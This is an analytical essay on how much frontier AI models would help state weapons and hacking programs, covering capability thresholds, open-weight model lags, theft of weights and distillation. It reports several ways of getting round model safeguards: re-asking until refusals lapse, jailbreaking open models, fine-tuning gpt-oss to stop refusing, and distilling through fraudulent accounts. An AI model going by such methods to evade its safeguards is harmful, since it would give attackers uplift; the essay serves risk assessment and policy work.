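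### A threshold for replacing experts

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons is now about replacing scarce experts, but in April 2026 it still covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that many models already met this standard if taken literally, because they made such teams generally more productive. It argued that the threshold was meant for a much larger change, comparable to giving a team continuous access to a world-leading expert.

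By June Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to the current test, whether a model can "functionally substitute" for those experts. The new test is clearer, and a threshold that every useful research tool crosses would be of little use to a developer. But the test measures only what a model would do for a team that lacks such an expert. A model that makes a team's existing expert twice as fast may still fall below the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticized the new wording for ignoring every kind of help except replacing scarce expertise.

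In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to make new weapons. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams doing such work and "materially increase their chances of success". It still concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August risk report also found possibly significant uplift to relevant threat actors but concluded that the threshold had not been crossed.

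Anthropic based its June judgement on exercises on paper and did not observe any weapons program. Still, it is the developer's own assessment, and it contradicts the assumption that a team with experts gains almost nothing from a model.

Anthropic's reasons for concluding that the model is below the threshold aren't very reassuring about such teams either. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR notes that the conclusion depends mostly on people finding the model weak in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. A team of good scientists can supply much of that itself, so these weaknesses may do little to stop the model from assisting experts, even if they stop it from replacing them.

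### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. On one view, it is the main obstacle to making biological weapons, because a model can provide instructions but not the skill to follow them. Anthropic warned that in the virology trial even a perfect protocol would have left a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that participants wanted to see the work done.

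*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They use these cases to identify what makes such projects succeed, and argue that a language model can put it into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon.

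Their dialogues show that models can write the instructions, but not that a novice could follow them. The Norwegian case does involve someone who did the work, but it is a single success in chemistry, achieved without a language model. If determined people can acquire the skill without AI, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assume, but the baseline is also higher, so the model adds less.

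Laboratory results don't settle how much tacit knowledge matters. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the group without models succeeded. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and basic protocols and saw no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well. Very few people completed the harder parts of the later trial. Poor manual skill can't be the whole explanation, since the models also gave out wrong information. The importance of tacit knowledge probably varies a good deal between techniques.

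The two views have almost opposite implications for novices and for programs with skilled staff. If hands-on skill is the bottleneck, novices gain little from a model, but a state laboratory already has people who can turn its advice into results. A developer who cites tacit knowledge to play down the risk from novices is therefore giving a reason to expect a model to complement the staff's skills in state programs. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a model can also supply some of the skill, and the people who lack it gain the most. A skilled program then loses part of its advantage, but it can still use the model to save time and get help in neighboring fields.

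Neither view makes the model redundant. The tacit-knowledge view would limit a program's gain only if the program lacked the particular skill its project needed, which can happen even in a generally competent program. Staff who can grow a virus in a flask may not know how to produce it in quantity. We would need to look at the histories of governments' weapons programs to see how often they have run into such gaps.

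## Can domestic and open-weight models replace the frontier model?

A program with a gap in its skills may be able to fill it with an open-weight or domestic model instead of the strongest model on the market. This can also be more private, because a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign company sees its questions. But the program gives up some ability, because the strongest models so far have been closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and sells access.

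### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day in the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and counted the time back to the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged these daily lags.

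"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. A model that is probably somewhat weaker can therefore count as equal. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier.

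Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before it. AISI also tested both models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI's summary figure of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far V4-Pro lags.

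Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research compared the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete and put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to the news site The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure, which is for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
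| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much to show whether the gap in hacking narrowed or widened during 2026. Epoch also warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside hosting services, which may make open models perform worse than they should. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't make the special effort to get the best out of them that a state team presumably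 would.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because when progress is fast, a program only a few months behind may be using a much weaker model. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

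None of these estimates measures how well a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. A developer therefore cannot use a four-month lag in hacking ability as evidence that a government's biologists have a good substitute.

### What an average can hide

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The average lag across many tasks can be small even if the lag is large on the task that matters most. The mix of tasks also affects the result. Of AISI's 70 short tasks, 43 require at most about three years of cybersecurity experience, and only eight require ten or more. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the older closed models at every level of difficulty, but eight tasks are not many for judging expert work.

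The clearest example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested it together on two hacking evaluations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to develop an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The benchmark gives partial credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

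| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3's average score was a bit less than half that of the leading models, but it produced no complete exploits in 41 attempts, while they succeeded about half the time. Its result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is still far below theirs. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had no verified solutions on the hardest set of problems.

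If an operation needs a new browser exploit and the model can't write one, its skill at the other steps doesn't help. An agency with experienced exploit developers can have them write the exploit themselves and leave the rest to Kimi K3, but an agency without them may gain a great deal from the stronger model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the uneven results. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as an American official has alleged, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. If this speculation is right, substitutes may be weakest in the areas where developers have the strongest safeguards.

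AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. Their comparison therefore applies to a state that has stolen the weights or found a reliable way around the safeguards. A state using an ordinary account would get less from the closed models than the testers did, so Kimi K3 would be a better substitute for them in that case.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) estimates how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on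 challenges that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold for both biology and hacking. It may have been slightly better at biology than the open models, but not by enough to substantially advance what anyone could already download. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

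The researchers assessed gpt-oss's marginal contribution fairly carefully. They tested the model as an attacker could modify it, rather than with its refusals intact, and they tested the substitutes rather than assuming they were equally good. They gave gpt-oss extra training and the rival models none, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's marginal contribution, since the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training. They also checked gpt-oss against a fixed threshold.

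The study found that one open model added little to other open models, which doesn't settle how much a closed model would add to a state program. It also found that an open model still fell short of a closed one almost four months older, even after OpenAI's own researchers had done their best to strengthen it. A state that plans to make up the difference by fine-tuning an open model can't count on doing better than they did.

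Both comparisons have since changed. On Epoch's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148.2. Kimi's lead over o3 is well within the margin of error, but open models have at least caught up with the closed model that OpenAI used as a reassuring comparison. A developer who repeated the study now could more easily show that a new release adds little to existing open models, but would have more trouble showing that the result is safe in absolute terms.

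Some open-weight developers have become more cautious about hacking risks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them. That gave defenders a short head start, but any state can now use the model without restriction.

### What Chinese state hackers choose

The best evidence on which models state hackers use comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026) reported the firm's finding that groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop advanced malware. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it found that DeepSeek's models were generally the most popular.

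According to the full story, which NDTV also ran, the hackers like DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little to run, is easy to customize and has weak safeguards against hacking. Kimi K3 is more powerful, but TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving it and believes it is too expensive for the hackers to run. The firm's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to bypass.

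TeamT5 based its account partly on scripts and logs it obtained from the hackers' operations. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Another, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. At least one group, Slime22, used Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network.

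AISI's tests support the claim about cost. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro's safeguards were also weak. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

These findings lend some support to the argument for leaving states out. If experienced hackers can double their output with a cheap, weaker model, much of what AI does for them doesn't require a frontier model. That is especially plausible for routine jobs such as mapping a network. But the doubling is a comparison over time, so new hires or new orders may also have contributed to it. TeamT5 also sees only some of the activity. Lee (2026) points out in *Dark models* that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal misuse of their models, so outsiders have fewer ways to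 learn about attacks that use them. After a July attack on the Taiwanese government, investigators couldn't tell which model the attackers had used.

The hackers' preference for DeepSeek also cannot show that safeguards against states are unnecessary, because they chose it while those safeguards were in place. Suppose a frontier model would be worth 10 to a group without safeguards, but the effort of getting around them reduces that to 5. If DeepSeek is worth 7, the group chooses DeepSeek, but it would switch and gain 3 if the developer dropped the safeguards. If the frontier model were worth only 7.1 without safeguards, the group would still choose DeepSeek, but would gain only 0.1 if they were dropped. An observer would see the same choice in both cases, although the safeguards prevent a much larger gain in the first.

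To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the group could do with an unguarded frontier model. Hackers still put effort into using Western models, which suggests that they find these models more useful than the alternatives, at least on some tasks. Li's remark about effort also suggests that safeguards are part of why they settle for less capable models. If a developer weakened its safeguards because hackers already use DeepSeek, some of them could switch to the developer's model.

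The remark about Kimi K3's price also suggests that state attackers can have limited budgets. A government may be able to afford any model, but the people who carry out its operations often work in small units or for contractors. The same story describes a company of about ten people that sold hacking tools to at least four groups, one of which appears to overlap with a group that American prosecutors have tied to the Chinese government. A safety case that assumes every state attacker has the best model available in the country will overestimate the baseline of many of them.

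### When a lead of a few months matters

If a state's alternatives matched every frontier ability after six months, doing without the frontier model would delay the state by six months. That is usually a modest loss for a weapons program that takes ten years, though it matters more if a war or an inspection is close. This reasoning fails if the alternatives never gain the ability the state needs. A six-month delay can matter much more in hacking, because the flaw the attacker wanted to use may be gone by then.

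Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how valuable a temporary lead can be. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software, and provided up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to use the model before attackers had anything similar.

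AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack. It completed all the steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded on 73% of expert-level short tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended targets.

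Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Kimi K3 completed the simulation The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten, so open models were still less reliable. They also had not caught up on writing complete exploits.

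Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding unknown software flaws from writing exploits for them, two abilities that an attacker needs. On tests that mostly measure exploit writing, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The frontier model's advantage at finding flaws is less certain. Twenty-one major organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, but Epoch notes that spending on the search also rose sharply. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. GLM-5.2, an open model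 that matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks, might find similar flaws, though AISI did not test it on Firefox.

Even so, a short lead could be most valuable to an advanced state for finding unknown flaws, because the state can store what it finds and use it long after the lead has disappeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier model lets an agency find ten extra flaws a month for four months, and that each month others discover and fix a tenth of those it already holds. At the end of the lead it has about 34 extra flaws, and a year later it still has about ten. If defenders also get a strong model and fix half of the remaining flaws each month, only about four are left after three months. The harm from a temporary lead therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders catch up, and a restricted release like Mythos Preview's is meant to speed them up.

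Fixing a flaw doesn't undo what an attacker has already done with it. The attacker still has any documents it stole, and an agency that used the flaw to enter a power company's network may have left other ways back in. An agency that wants lasting access therefore needs a flaw to work only once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many experts believe China is gaining this kind of access to critical networks in advance so that it can disrupt them if war breaks out.

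Attackers can also exploit the time between a fix's publication and its installation, because the fix shows where the flaw was. Anthropic says Mythos Preview independently built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and built 8 exploits that took full control of a machine from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. This work used to depend on scarce specialists, and even a large agency has a limited number of them. But Mythos Preview's lead here doesn't seem to have lasted long. In late October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. An open model can therefore now do a version of the same job, but the tests used different fixes and conditions, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

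### States with and without strong domestic models

Of the countries whose hackers worry American companies, China has the best domestic substitutes. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are all Chinese, and a Chinese agency could in principle get their models before release or get help from the engineers who built them. It may also have models that outsiders have never tested. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Chinese security firm 360 Security Technology has claimed to have a model equivalent to Mythos, but a company has obvious reasons to claim this, and the Chinese models that CAISI has tested still trail the American ones. The magazine's interviewees caution that most of what outsiders know comes from individual incidents, from which they can infer little about the AI available to the Chinese state as a whole.

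A state with no strong models of its own can download most of the models China publishes. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. The hackers may have no connection to the Russian government, but any government agency could use the same weights. Once a foreign government has downloaded them, it can keep using them without China's goodwill.

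A foreign agency that uses Chinese open-weight models depends on Chinese companies for the next version. Epoch's data list some of Alibaba's stronger models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through the company's own service. To use them, the agency has to send its requests to Alibaba, which could read them or cut off its access. If other developers also stopped publishing weights, or held back the models with the most dangerous abilities, China's own agencies might keep their access while everyone else fell further behind.

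The cost of running the models is another constraint. If Kimi K3 is too expensive for Chinese state hackers, it is probably too expensive for many poorer programs as well, and they would realistically have to use a cheaper, weaker model. They are also less likely to have exploit developers who can do what the model can't. Two states that have downloaded the same open-weight model may therefore gain very different amounts from a frontier one. China's most capable agencies may gain mainly speed and a few months' lead, while a poorer program may gain a skill it can't get any other way.

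## Does the option of stealing or copying a model remove its uplift?

A program that can't get a skill from open-weight or domestic models could try to steal the frontier model. Stolen weights would be the strongest alternative because they would give the program the model's full ability without the developer's safeguards or logs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of theft to those of an open-weight release, except that the stolen model is usually more capable and may have no mitigations.

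According to a RAND report on securing model weights (2024), a state that steals the weights still needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees need, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. The state also needs engineers who can get the model running without the developer's software.

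The cost of running a stolen model depends on how heavily the program uses it. RAND put the price of running a leading model in 2024 at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, 50 scientists each using a million tokens a day would cost less than $92,000 a year. Hacking can cost much more, since an agency may want to run many copies at once on long attacks. If Kimi K3 is already too expensive for Chinese state hackers, a stolen frontier model may be too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models improve mainly by computing for longer on each answer, stealing the weights saves a smaller share of the total cost.

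The state also needs a new theft for each new model. Suppose it has an independent 20% chance of stealing each of three successive models. It then has a 49% chance of getting at least one, but only a 20% chance of getting the newest. An older model may be enough for a weapons program, but a hacking agency facing defenders with newer models may need the newest.

### How well developers can resist a state

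RAND's report introduced the classes that developers and researchers commonly use to describe attackers. RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts, sorted hacking operations into five operational capacity (OC) categories, and defined a matching security level (SL) for each.

| Category | Operations it covers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts and completely untargeted attacks | SL1 |
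| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 |

The categories rank operations rather than countries. The same agency may run OC4 operations every week and an OC5 operation once every several years, so its chance of stealing a model depends partly on how much its government wants that model.

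RAND said that SL5 protection was not yet possible, but its experts disagreed most about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Developers have claimed much less than SL5. In 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover attacks by state programs that specifically target the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, and others have made no public security commitments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that AI projects fell "far short" of state-proof security.

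Work on stronger protection is at an early stage. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched research projects on unusually ambitious security, which it had described as public goals rather than hard commitments. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and buying hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special buildings for running models at SL5, with limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be inconvenient for a company that sells access over the internet and updates its product often. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described protection against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in the field.

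A state that can steal a model hasn't necessarily done so. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The lack of documented theft is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

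### Theft as a chance

Theft has only some probability of success, and that probability should cover every step needed to use the model in time. With invented numbers, if a state has a 40% chance of a successful intrusion, then a 70% chance of having enough chips and a 70% chance of having the right engineers, its overall chance is about 20%. The argument for leaving states out often assumes instead that a state can have the weights if it chooses to.

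Consider again the invented less advanced program that has a 0.20 chance of success without the model and 0.35 with it. If it has a 20% chance of stealing a working copy, its baseline is

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.23

An account that looks lawful, perhaps held by a front company, still raises the program's chance by 0.12, from 0.23 to 0.35, so the harm the account adds falls only from 45 to 36.

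In general, the option of theft reduces the added harm from an account by the same percentage as the chance of theft. To bring the added harm below a limit of 5, the developer would have to believe that the program had about an 89% chance of stealing the model, which few developers would want to state in a safety case.

A government that loses its accounts might try harder to steal the weights, raising its chance of succeeding from 20% to 30%. The baseline would then be 0.245, and an account would add 31.5 percentage points. This is a reason to improve security when blocking state customers, but blocking them would still have most of its benefit.

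The states most likely to steal a model successfully are those that can run OC5 operations, and many of them probably have advanced weapons programs that gain little from it. The advanced state in the earlier example gained 10 from the model, so if it had a 60% chance of stealing it, an account would add 4. A less advanced program in a country with weak hackers might have a 2% chance, and an account would still add about 44. A poor country can be an exception if it invests heavily in its hackers, and RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends between 10% and 20% of its military budget on hacking. But a developer can't assume that a program with gaps in its biology expertise has hackers who are good enough to steal the model.

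### Where the missing harm goes

In the example, the option of theft lowers the added harm from an account by 9, but the program may still use the stolen model. With a 20% chance of theft, the model's existence raises the program's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.23 even if the developer never sells access, which adds the same 9 in harm.

| Chance of theft | Baseline with the option of theft | Harm added by theft | Further harm added by an account | Total |
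|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.335 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

So a developer with terrible security could report that its product adds almost nothing to a state program, and the product would look harmless only because the state already had it.

Harm from theft is partly traceable to the developer, because it built the model and decided how well to protect it. The right baseline therefore depends on what the developer is deciding. If it is deciding whether to open an existing model to customers, it can use 0.23, provided that it counts the 9 from theft separately. If it is deciding whether to train the model at all, it should use 0.20, because a state can't steal a model that doesn't exist. Both baselines would include the option of stealing a rival's equally capable model.

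The total in the table may also be too low, because it counts only one program. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could pass the model on. If the program shared its copy with two similar programs that had no other way to get it, a 20% chance of theft would add 27 instead of 9.

### Is the argument circular?

A developer might leave theft by states out of its security standard because states would gain little from the weights. It might also say that states gain little from the product because they could steal the weights. Accepting both claims for these reasons is circular reasoning.

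Choosing better numbers can't fix the circular argument. The option of theft makes an account less valuable only if the stolen weights would be useful. If they would raise a program's chance of success by 0.15, a security standard that leaves out thieves ignores a serious harm. If they would raise it by only 0.001, the state also gains little from an account, and the developer can say so without mentioning theft.

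The two exclusions support each other when separate evidence shows that the model adds little. For example, tests might find that a state's experts do almost as well with the best open-weight model as with a copy of the frontier model without safeguards. The state would then gain little from either using the model through an account or stealing it. Anthropic's 2025 policy tied the exclusion to capability tests, which avoided the circular reasoning, at least on paper.

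Theft can be a reason to change a developer's priorities. If a particular state almost certainly has the weights already, classifiers on the product will do little to hold that state back, and the developer may do better to spend the money on defending against other attackers. But the developer still has to report what the state could do with its copy as residual risk.

### Copying a model through its answers

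A state or company that can't steal a model's weights may be able to copy some of its ability by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions. RAND listed unauthorized distillation as a way to obtain a model's abilities, but in 2024 its experts mostly agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

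More evidence is now available, though nearly all of it comes from companies that say they were copied. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

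In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter described in a Reuters story carried by Euronext. By September, its count for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added. The September report covers seven laboratories in China and gives totals for five of them.

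| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic's count for DeepSeek was about 80 times higher in those two weeks than in the whole campaign it had reported in February. Better detection may explain some of that increase. The totals are also a poor measure of how much ability the laboratories gained, because a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful for training than a large set of ordinary ones.

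The accused companies said little in public when the allegations first appeared. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when its article was published. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and it did not reply to Chen and Zhang (2026) either. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime itself of training on purchased records of conversations with Claude.

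Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't rebut the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic used its June letter to ask Congress to penalize the laboratories and close loopholes in their access to American chips. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence and that industry partners supported the attribution in some of the February cases, but outsiders can't check its counts.

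### What a copy inherits

Distillation transfers some of a model's ability, but not its weights. The quality of the copy depends on the copier's starting model, the answers collected from the original, and whether the copier has enough chips for training. A program that lacks strong models of its own is therefore unlikely to make a good copy. It is more likely to benefit when a Chinese company makes one and publishes the weights.

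The original model's safeguards do not transfer to a copy. According to Anthropic's September report, its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the answers it was trained on contain little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. It published no measurements with this claim, so the size of the effect is unknown.

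General reasoning may not be enough for the most specialized tasks. Kimi K3 couldn't write complete browser exploits, though Anthropic says its developer, Moonshot, had been training on Claude's answers. Zhipu apparently thought it needed answers specifically about hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic reports that safeguards made the attempt less effective, and that Zhipu switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits came from distillation.

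### Is a copy an independent alternative?

Once a company has published a distilled model, a state can use it whatever happens to the original. But the copy might have been weaker, or never made, without access to the original. In February, Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax expected to need each new Anthropic model to keep up.

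Suppose the less advanced program would have a 0.20 chance of success with open models trained without distillation, 0.26 with distilled open models, and 0.35 with the original model. A developer that includes the distilled models in the baseline would find that its own model adds 0.09, or 27 in harm. But its model also added 0.06, or 18 in harm, through the copies. Counting the copies as independent would leave out two-fifths of the model's total effect.

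The original model may have answered some requests that customers sent to domestic models. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as though their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One DeepSeek customer whose requests reached Claude was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defense. A study of which models such customers chose would have counted these requests as use of DeepSeek and overestimated how well DeepSeek could replace Claude. This problem doesn't affect a state that runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

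Whether a developer should count copies in the baseline depends on what it is deciding. If it is deciding whether to withdraw a model that others have already copied, it should count the copies because withdrawal won't remove them. If it is deciding whether to release a new model, it can't count copies that nobody could make without the release. Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Restricting access to a model can therefore delay copies as well as direct use, including for less advanced programs that are waiting for someone to publish a copy.

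## What does state hackers' use of American models show?

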